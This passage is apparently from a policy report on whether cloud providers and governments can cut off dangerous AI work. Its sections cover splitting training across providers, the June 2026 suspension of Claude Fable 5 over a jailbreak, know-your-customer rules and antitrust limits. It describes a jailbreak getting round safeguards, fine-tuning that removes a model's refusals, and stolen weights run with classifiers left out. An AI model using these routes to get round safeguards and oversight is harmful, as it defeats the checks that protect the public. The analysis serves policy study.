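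The same design would make a cloud cutoff less disruptive. If a developer had split its training run equally across eight providers and one of them closed the developer's account, the run could continue on the other seven with seven eighths of the computing power. The developer could add a replacement site later without stopping the run.

For a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, eight sites would need 12,500 H100s each. If the split wasted as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, the run would take about 217 days instead of 145 and cost $1.4 billion instead of $900 million, at $2.60 per chip-hour. The links between sites would probably be fast enough. An update for a trillion-parameter model, at 4 bits per parameter, is half a terabyte, which would take about seven minutes to send over a 10-gigabit link. If the sites exchanged updates once an hour, they could send most of the data while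 training continued.

If the developer rented the same 100,000 chips as 12,500 separate servers, the sixfold penalty would stretch the run to almost two and a half years and raise its cost to about $5.4 billion. The model would not fit on one server, so the developer would have to split it between machines, as Pluralis does, or group the servers and make sure each group had fast links. The developer would also have to deal with thousands of hosts and constant failures.

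Eight medium clusters are much easier to obtain than one large one. Only about a dozen companies have 100,000 H100e at one site or at closely linked sites, but many neoclouds could supply 12,500 chips if they had enough free. Each provider would also see only part of the run. With the 1.5-fold penalty, each site would perform about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule's 10^26 threshold for closed models. Rules that count each provider's share separately could therefore fail to cover the run.

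No developer is publicly known to have trained a frontier-scale model across sites rented from several providers. The models in Google's DiLoCo experiments were small, and Google owns its data centres. The closest frontier examples have come from single companies with fast private networks. Google, for example, trained its first Gemini models at several sites and, according to SemiAnalysis, was also connecting its campuses around Omaha with high-bandwidth fibre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites and thousands of kilometres, but predicts that companies will build larger single sites first. A developer refused service by cloud providers would have a stronger reason to try training across many sites sooner, but would have to do the engineering without Google's staff or private network.

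### Dangerous work that needs only a small run

Some dangerous projects need only fine-tuning rather than a large training run. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further to change its behavior or improve it at a particular task. Lidin and colleagues turned Covenant-72B into a chatbot with 14.8 billion tokens of further training, about 1.3% of what the original run used. One server with eight B200 GPUs could do that in about ten days.

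Fine-tuning even a very large open-weight model takes few chips. Fireworks AI, which sells fine-tuning, lists 64 B200s for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Renting them would cost about $10,000 a day at the same price per H100e. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips are enough. Applied Compute, which also sells training, used reinforcement learning to turn the newer Kimi K3 into a coding agent and completed 50 training steps within a day.

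A group that wanted to remove a model's refusals, or make it better at breaking into computers, could use the same methods. If one provider refused, the group could order eight or 64 chips elsewhere the same day. But fine-tuning mostly redirects and improves abilities that a model already has, so the danger depends heavily on how capable the best open-weight models are. Small specialised models such as AlphaFold 2 are a separate risk, since some need even less computing than Covenant-72B did.

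Reinforcement learning could further reduce the need for cloud providers. According to Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*, generating attempts at problems often takes more than 90% of the running time, and ordinary Macs can do it. Only the updates to the model then need a data-centre chip. Pluralis sells this approach and has an interest in making it sound easy, but INTELLECT-2 had already shown that the work can be divided this way.

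## Stopping a model that is already deployed

Once a developer has trained and released a model, a cutoff can only interrupt inference. Someone must either take away the machines that run the model or make its operator switch it off. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic switch off two models, and users lost access the same evening.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work.

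Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors and cloud providers, tested Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets round its safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

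On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. Eastern Time the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, a source at the company told Axios. Anthropic did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

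Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50 p.m., according to a copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Axios reports that users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Compliance took three and a half to five hours from the letter, or about nine hours from the 1 p.m. call. By 11:04 p.m. Notion, which sells office software, had disabled Fable 5 in its product and moved customers' automated agents to an older Claude model, Opus 4.8, according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026).

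### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. David Sacks, a White House adviser, later wrote that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau BIS, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said other departments had not formally reviewed it and the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

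Officials may also have been worried about China. Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though the evidence was unclear, and Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this with the company (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor because of the company's contract dispute with the Pentagon.

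In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow, describing it as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It warned that recalling models over such findings would halt new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

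Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot to lose, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. But on 9 June an official at the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that his team had built a jailbreak for Fable 5 in only a few hours. In two more days, the team extended it to some multi-step attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic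 to disable new frontier models* (2026). Amazon's finding looks like a weak reason to recall a model, but the government's broader worry about the safeguards had some basis.

### Whether using a model is an export

BIS can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter. It has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A separate rule treats a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as having exported it to that person's country.

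Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this authority plausible but uncertain. The authority applies most clearly to a model's weights, but someone who uses Claude over the internet receives only its answers. The government might argue that some answers are controlled technology, for example if they help to build a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein doubts that this argument would clearly justify a ban on all foreign use.

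Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises further problems. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, including Russia and China, but applied its order to foreigners from every country. BIS had also written in 2016 that "potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with constitutional free speech protections.

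No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, which makes legal software, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Another developer might challenge such an order in court, but would risk prosecution if it kept its model running in the meantime.

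### What ended the suspension

Talks in Washington were deadlocked by 16 June. On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, but Fable 5 stayed offline (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

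By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Government researchers tested the safeguards and, Anthropic says, found them extremely strong. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

According to Lutnick's letter, as summarised in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement. Spencer Fane objects that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

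### Why the order worked

Fable 5 was a hosted model, meaning it ran on machines controlled by Anthropic and its partners, and users could only send it requests. Users who download a model's weights can run them anywhere, but Anthropic had not published Fable 5's weights, so its lawful users had no copy to run themselves.

Amazon's main contribution was to warn of the jailbreak, which it learned of by testing the model, without having to inspect a customer's private workload. It removed both models from its cloud that evening, but only because Anthropic asked, according to a copy of Amazon's notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Amazon did not refuse to supply Anthropic with compute.

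A refusal by Amazon alone would have worked less well than the order to Anthropic. If Amazon had stopped offering Fable 5 on its cloud, customers could still have reached the model through Google, Microsoft or Anthropic itself. Closing Anthropic's whole account would have taken away a large part of its computing power but also disrupted the other Claude models. Anthropic could then have given Fable 5 priority on its remaining machines. The order was more precise because it left Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models running.

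The developer of a hosted model can also cut off a single customer. Some weeks before the order, the government asked Anthropic to end one telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic did so quickly. Hosting also made the repair possible, because Anthropic could apply its new classifier to all users at once.

All this depended on Anthropic obeying. The company resisted informal requests for much of the day and complied only when it received a legal order. It is based in the United States and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it could hardly risk prosecution. A developer abroad, or one prepared to break the law, would have felt less pressure. The order also left the weights intact, and anyone who had already stolen a copy could have kept using it.

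### A copy on one server

On the day of the order, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.7 Code, a one-trillion-parameter model that anyone can download, according to Lushbinary's *Self-Host Kimi K2.7 Code*. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that an export control "only works on something that lives in one place", though it concedes that downloadable models have not been shown to match Mythos. But Anthropic's tests suggest that someone who wanted only the results in Amazon's report could have got them from a Kimi model.

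Running a downloaded model takes little hardware compared with training one. A trillion parameters stored at 4 bits, or half a byte, each take up about 500 gigabytes. A server with eight chips of 192 gigabytes each has 1,536 gigabytes, which leaves about a terabyte for the model's working memory. A training cluster of 100,000 chips has 12,500 times as many. If the server's eight chips are Nvidia's latest, they are together as fast as about 20 H100s, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s is about 5,000 times as fast as that.

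Published requirements support this estimate. Moonshot AI lists eight Nvidia H200s, with about 1,100 gigabytes of memory in total, as the smallest practical setup for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits.

Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 can still run on one server if that server has recent chips. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells computing services. That is slightly too large for eight 192-gigabyte chips, and Yotta Labs advises using more than one server. But vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives a command for running the model on eight Nvidia B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs, both with 288 gigabytes of memory per chip.

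Eight of Nvidia's latest chips have the computing power of about 20 H100s. Renting them costs about $1,250 a day at $2.60 per H100-hour, so a group could run a model on them for 18 days, as long as Anthropic's suspension lasted, for about $22,500. Buying the server would cost about $640,000 at Colossus 2's cost per H100-equivalent, which includes the building and power equipment.

A single provider's refusal would do little to stop such a group. Dozens of other firms rent out eight chips at a time, and moving the model means copying a file of one or two terabytes. Even if every cloud provider refused, the group could run the model on its own server in an office with enough power and cooling. Removing the weights from the website that hosts them would stop new downloads from there but would not delete existing copies.

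The group could also avoid the safeguards at the centre of the dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic's classifiers are separate systems that run alongside its model, so someone with a stolen copy could leave them out. Safeguards trained into the model would remain, but fine-tuning can weaken or remove them. Anthropic sent out a repair for Fable 5, but users of a stolen copy could ignore any repair the developer released.

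### A service with millions of users

An operator that offers an open-weight model to the public needs much more hardware than a small group does. Suppose ten million people use Kimi K3 each day, and the model generates 20,000 tokens for each of them, including hidden reasoning. That is 2 × 10^11 tokens a day, or about 2.3 million a second. K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, with about two operations per parameter, so the service performs about 4.8 × 10^17 operations a second.

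If each H100 runs at a tenth of its peak speed, the service needs about 4,800 of them on average. If demand at the busiest hour is three times the average, it needs about 14,400. Processing users' questions and documents would require more. This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, but it shows why a popular service needs many thousands of chips.

The table compares the hardware for different uses, assuming Nvidia's latest chips and the same rent as before. The 64-chip cluster is the smallest that Moonshot recommends for serving K3 to customers, according to Northflank, which sells hosting software.

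| Use | Chips | H100e | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server for a small group | 8 | 20 | $1,250 |
| One cluster for serving customers | 64 | 160 | $10,000 |
| A service with ten million daily users | 5,760 | 14,400 | $900,000 |
| A training run on 100,000 H100e | 40,000 | 100,000 | $6.2 million |

A public service of this size is again exposed to a cloud cutoff, though less so than a frontier-scale training run. Each cluster runs its own copy of the model, so the operator can rent 90 clusters from several firms in different places. If it rented equally from three providers and one cut it off, it would lose a third of its capacity. It would need about 1,900 chips to replace that, which many neoclouds could supply if they had chips free. Until it replaced them, some users would face limits or long waits and might leave, as many did when Parler and Kiwi Farms went offline. The operator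 would also struggle to hide, because it has to advertise and take payments.

How much a cutoff would hinder a harmful use therefore depends on how much computing the use needs, which may be very little. A fraud that holds personal conversations with millions of victims needs thousands of chips, so losing a provider would limit how many people it could reach. A group searching for one serious flaw in a bank's software might need only a single server for a few weeks. K3 can write more than 100 tokens a second for one user on Nvidia's newest hardware, or about ten million a day, and a server can work on several tasks at once. If that is enough to find the flaw, the group could still find it after losing all but one eight-chip server in a 100,000-chip cluster.

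## Whether providers could refuse a customer together

A developer refused by one provider needs only one other to accept it, so refusal works only if every provider with enough capacity refuses. Suppose each such provider has a 90% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refuse is 59% if there are five (0.9^5) and 12% if there are twenty (0.9^20). To be 90% sure that nobody accepts, each provider's chance of refusing would have to be about 98% with five providers and 99.5% with twenty.

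The number of providers that could host a frontier-scale run is probably closer to five than to twenty, but a smaller project has far more choice. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) rated 84 firms that rent out AI chips and tracked 209. Even if each of the 209 independently had a 99% chance of refusing a customer, the chance that all of them would refuse is only 12%.

### Shared warnings and high bids

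The hosts would not decide independently, since they would probably all see the same evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the evidence is convincing, and each host refuses with a probability of 99% if it is and 81% if it isn't. Each host still refuses 90% of the time on average, but the chance that all twenty refuse rises from 12% to 42%.

Each provider would have a financial incentive to break a joint refusal. A developer that most hosts have turned away can offer its whole budget to the one that accepts. At $6 per chip-hour, three times the $2 rate, a run of 5 × 10^26 operations would bring its host about $2.1 billion, or roughly 40% of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue. The host's managers can also tell themselves that another provider would take the customer anyway, so refusing would achieve nothing.

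The table shows how much difference it makes if one host is tempted, such as a neocloud near bankruptcy that is as likely to accept the customer as to refuse.

| Assumption | All of five refuse | All of twenty refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Each host refuses with a probability of 90%, independently | 59% | 12% |
| Shared evidence, either convincing (99% each) or not (81% each) | 65% | 42% |
| 90% each, except for one tempted host | 33% | 7% |
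| 99% each, except for one tempted host | 48% | 41% |

While that one host remains undecided, no warning to the others can raise the chance of a complete refusal above 50%.

The refusals also have to last, because the developer can keep asking. If each of five hosts has a 2% chance each month of changing its mind, the chance that all five keep refusing is 55% over six months and 30% over a year.

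### Identity checks for cloud customers

Because all banks have to check their customers, a money launderer turned away by one bank should face the same checks at the next. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a similar duty for firms that rent out AI chips. It would apply only to customers whose total computing passed a threshold. They suggested setting this at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. Providers could calculate each customer's total from the chip-hours they already bill. Providers would get warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would end access at 100% if the customer had not completed the checks.

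The provider would identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), check these details against government registries, and ask in general terms what the computing was for. It would report customers who matched a high-risk profile, such as those with unexplained funding or requests for far more compute than today's leading models need. The government could then direct the provider to pause or end service.

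Egan and Heim also want providers to share information, so that a customer can't avoid the threshold by splitting its order among them. They suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two firms identify the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

These measures would mainly catch customers who hide their identity. A well-known developer that Microsoft had refused would pass an identity check at Oracle, so the scheme would affect that developer only if providers also checked its conduct. Egan and Heim mention that if the government made safe development practices mandatory, providers could ask for confirmation that a customer follows them before granting access. Every provider would then apply the same test, and a developer that failed it would gain nothing by moving to another.

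Providers might ignore such a duty until somebody enforced it, as most banks did. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, and customers became more evasive.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed its own version. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that foreign hackers rent American servers, carry out an attack and quickly move to replacement servers. Providers had no uniform practice for identifying customers, and normally required little more than an email address and a means of payment. Under the proposal, three things would trigger action:

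- when a foreign customer opened or kept an account, the provider would have to verify the customer's identity, and foreign resellers would have to do the same;
- when a deal could let a foreign customer train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, the provider would have to report it;
- when Commerce found, after an investigation, that a foreign person or country had a pattern of using American cloud services for cyberattacks, it could order providers to restrict or close accounts.

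The Commerce Department would decide which technical features make a model reportable and update the definition as the technology changes. According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), the reports would cover the expected amount of computing, the start and end dates, and the customer's cybersecurity.

The rule applied only to foreign customers, so an American developer refused by one provider could have moved to another without anyone having to file a report.

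Industry objected even to this limited scope. Some companies warned that honest developers would move to foreign clouds to avoid the checks, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Others doubted that the checks would stop skilled hackers, who know how to get round identity verification. ITIF, a think tank that favours innovation, argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the rule would be ineffective, create privacy risks and make American clouds less competitive. Allison and Triolo expected these complaints to change the rule's details but not to stop it.

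They expected a final version by the end of 2024, but Commerce does not appear to have issued one. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still lists it as proposed, though the entry relies on a copy from March 2025. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the duty to report training runs. The identity checks are based on an earlier order, which he signed in 2021.

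Commerce's November 2026 rule on remote access has since introduced a different duty. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule is meant to find companies from China and other restricted countries, so a data centre could comply fully and still rent to a reckless American developer.

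### Nvidia's approval of cloud customers

A chip supplier could coordinate many small clouds without an agreement among them. In 2026 Nvidia reportedly tried, for commercial reasons, to control which customers some of them served.

Under the AI Compute Partnership, announced on 1 July, Nvidia guarantees a neocloud's income from new chips. In return, Nvidia would receive half of any rent above a base rate that covers the neocloud's costs, according to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources in *Nvidia pauses revenue-sharing deals with AI cloud companies* (Mint). The same sources said Nvidia told some providers to rent the chips only to customers it approved, and preferred several smaller AI companies to one large tenant. Some providers objected that they should be free to choose their own customers.

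Nvidia employees also worried that the programme could attract antitrust scrutiny. The Journal reported in late August that Nvidia had paused some of the deals, but could not establish exactly why. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* describes Nvidia's response as a denial, but in the quoted statement Nvidia says only that the business model "is still in place and continues to evolve", and doesn't mention customer approval.

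These arrangements cover a lot of computing power. The two partners named at the launch, Sharon AI and Firmus, signed up for up to 210,000 chips between them, according to TNW's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026). That is about 525,000 H100e, enough for five clusters of 100,000 H100e each. By late August Nvidia had made $36 billion of commitments, typically for six years.

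The guarantee could help keep a neocloud from accepting a customer that other providers have refused. A neocloud that gets paid for empty machines can afford to turn a customer away, and if Nvidia must approve each customer, it can block even a high bidder. Nvidia would only have to add safety to its reasons for withholding approval. But Nvidia reportedly prefers smaller companies, which would, if anything, help a mid-sized developer that a hyperscaler had refused.

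Such terms would leave most of the largest sites untouched. According to TNW, the programme never included the hyperscalers, which can buy chips without Nvidia's credit, and Google and Amazon also design their own. Nvidia could in principle attach conditions to ordinary chip sales, as it reportedly has by refusing to sell to clouds that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. It can also refuse a cloud firm outright. Nvidia put Megaspeed, the Singapore company under criminal investigation, on its no-sell list in June 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). It did so a month after Commerce had asked for its sales records. In both cases the threat of legal trouble gave Nvidia a reason to act, and it might be less willing to lose sales over a safety concern that no law recognised.

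Relying on one company also means relying on its leaders' judgement. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The company reinstated him 11 days later, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Huang had lobbied President Trump for looser limits on chip sales to China, and NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) notes that it is not known whether the former executive influenced his lobbying. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

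### Antitrust law

American antitrust law generally lets a company choose its customers, but it restricts agreements among competitors not to serve someone, which are called group boycotts. Courts condemn some boycotts almost automatically, mainly when the firms involved have market power or control something a competitor needs. In other cases, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. A refused developer would argue that the largest cloud providers control a resource it needs and that several of them sell competing AI models.

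Safety might not be an adequate defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful. Refusing one customer because of test results is much narrower than banning price competition, so a court might be more willing to allow it. No American court appears to have ruled on a joint refusal of computing power for safety reasons.

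Providers are legally safer if they make no agreement. One provider can publish its evidence, and the others can read it and decide separately. Similar decisions are not illegal in themselves, but private discussions beforehand could make them look like a conspiracy. Publishing the evidence warns the other providers, but it doesn't deter them from accepting a customer's high bid, since no provider can get the others to promise that they will refuse too.

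Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may also restrict what competing providers can tell each other about customers. They are somewhat encouraged that the Justice Department and the FTC said well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust problems, and they recommend that the government publish similar guidance for compute. But customer orders are more sensitive than most threat reports because they reveal a competitor's sales and a developer's plans.

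If each cloud provider signed its own contract with a supplier like Nvidia, the providers would avoid a direct agreement with each other. Some antitrust risk would remain, because courts have sometimes found a conspiracy when firms accepted a common partner's terms on the understanding that their competitors would do the same.

### Investors judging their own investments

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Nvidia took more than $40 billion of equity stakes in AI companies in 2026, according to TNW, and it has promised to cover part of the rent on OpenAI's planned Ohio campus if OpenAI can't pay. If these four companies had to decide together whether to refuse OpenAI or Anthropic, at least one would lose money by refusing. A provider with a stake in one developer might also be too quick to refuse that developer's competitors.

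No provider would have a financial reason to defend a mid-sized developer with none of these investors. Providers could therefore most easily agree to refuse the kind of company least likely to be training the most capable model.

A provider may still report a problem with a customer it has a financial stake in. Amazon had already invested billions of dollars in Anthropic when it told the government about the jailbreak in Fable 5. But reporting the problem cost Amazon much less than closing Anthropic's account would have, and it left the decision to someone else.

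### Disagreement about danger

In that episode, the government and Anthropic also disagreed, on the same evidence, about how serious the jailbreak was. If Amazon had sent its report to twenty cloud providers instead, some would probably have refused Anthropic and others would have kept serving it.

Writing a common definition in advance is difficult too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, responded to the 2024 proposal in its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, advising Commerce to proceed only with the identity checks for now. To require reports on dangerous models, Commerce would first have to work out how to tell whether a model had "potential capabilities" for cyberattacks. A threshold based on computing power is much easier to agree on, since every provider can measure it, but it can't separate a dangerous model from a harmless one of the same size.

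### How careful the neoclouds are

A common standard also depends on its least careful member. There are no public tests of how well neoclouds vet their customers, but SemiAnalysis has tested their security. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests from April to July on 32 clusters from 25 providers. The testers could see information about other customers on shared machines. This information belonged to banks, universities, AI labs and one country's intelligence agency. In some cases, the testers could also break out of their own section of a server and take control of the whole server. In the worst case, they used one customer account to run code in another's area, though they owned both accounts.

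The testers relied on faulty settings and published weaknesses, some more than three years old, rather than new hacking techniques. A provider that has not installed a three-year-old fix may be no more thorough in tracing a customer's owners through several shell companies, though a firm with poor engineers could still have a good legal department. SemiAnalysis also sells research on the industry and has an interest in drawing attention to its ratings.

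The providers' response is more encouraging. Within the 90 days they were given, all of them fixed the problems or confirmed in writing that they were doing so. When a provider was slow or hostile, SemiAnalysis told the provider's current and prospective customers and investors, and says that this worked every time. The same pressure might also work on a neocloud that was about to accept a developer that other providers had refused. It would be weaker if the developer was offering more than the neocloud stood to lose.

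Even a careful provider may see little of what its customer is doing. Nanos and colleagues report that frontier developers usually rent bare machines and limit the operator to read-only access to its own systems.

### What the industry has promised

In August 2026 OpenAI published an open letter calling for collective action on cyber defence, which Anthropic and many other companies signed. Nanos and colleagues dismiss it as a string of clichés about sharing what works, and nothing they quote from it is about refusing a customer.

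The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the most obvious existing place for providers to coordinate. Its members share safety research and information about threats, but they have not publicly committed to refusing anyone compute. They joined as AI model developers, and neoclouds such as CoreWeave were not among the founders.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, come closest to a promise to stop dangerous work. Each company agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep severe risks below limits it had set. That promise covers the company's own models and does not require the company to turn away a cloud customer who is building a more dangerous one.

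## Government orders that bind every cloud provider

An agreement among cloud providers to refuse a customer can fail if one of them keeps serving it. A government order can bind them all at once and punish any that disobey. No government is known to have ordered every provider to drop an AI developer because its work was dangerous. The United States came closest on 27 February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. He objected that the company restricted its AI too much, not that its AI was unsafe. But his order would have reached nearly every large American cloud provider, and later lawsuits tested how much of it was legal.

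### The dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow its models "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

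The Pentagon held that the military decides how to use the tools it buys. Officials saw many grey areas in what counts as mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon, and thought it unworkable to argue over individual cases with a private company, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*. On 5 March, the Pentagon said it would not let a supplier interfere in the chain of command by restricting lawful uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that the restrictions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to O'Brien and Toropin's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (2026). Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the Pentagon, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call them in real time to ask for an exception.

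On 24 February, Hegseth had given Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

### What the order would have removed

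The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract since 2022. Anthropic rented most of its compute from Amazon and Google, so the order, read literally, would have taken away nearly all of it. It would also have ended sales of Claude through these four companies' clouds and new investment from them.

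Anthropic would have kept its staff, its money and any copies of its models stored elsewhere. It could have rented from firms with no military business, but few of those were large enough. Of the seven companies known in June 2026 to rent to outsiders and have 100,000 H100e at one site, five (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX) are military contractors. SpaceX, for example, could not have rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026. CoreWeave and Fluidstack would have remained available if they had no military customers, though their chip suppliers might also have had to choose between military business and supplying them.

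The Pentagon would have suffered too. It used Claude through contractors' platforms, and Hegseth wanted the service to continue for up to six months while the military found a replacement, but the contractors could not have hosted Claude without dealing with Anthropic.

In court, Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. That estimate seems to include the loss of customers but not the loss of access to computers, since the company earned about $17 billion in the third quarter alone.

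### The narrower designation

The formal decision, dated 3 March, covered much less. It rested on two supply-chain laws, sections 3252 and 4713, which let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its own systems and from contractors' work on them. Amodei said the notice applied only to the use of Claude as a "direct part of" military contracts.

Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence, according to O'Brien and Toropin. Amazon and Google also kept supplying Anthropic, and both expanded their agreements with it in April. Lockheed Martin, an arms maker that was Anthropic's customer rather than its supplier, said it would follow the government's direction and use other models.

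Hegseth never withdrew his broader order. Government lawyers later argued that he could not have meant it literally, because he had no authority to issue it. Yet they refused to agree to an injunction against it and said the Pentagon "will take action as needed". Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in San Francisco, pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce the order quietly by denying new contracts to firms that ignored it.

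The order stood for 27 days before Lin suspended it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions, but none of its large cloud providers is known to have left. Amazon and Google had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, and they had good reason to think the broad order would fail in court. A small developer might have lost its provider, which would have risked far more by annoying the Pentagon than by dropping the developer.

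### Two courts and two laws

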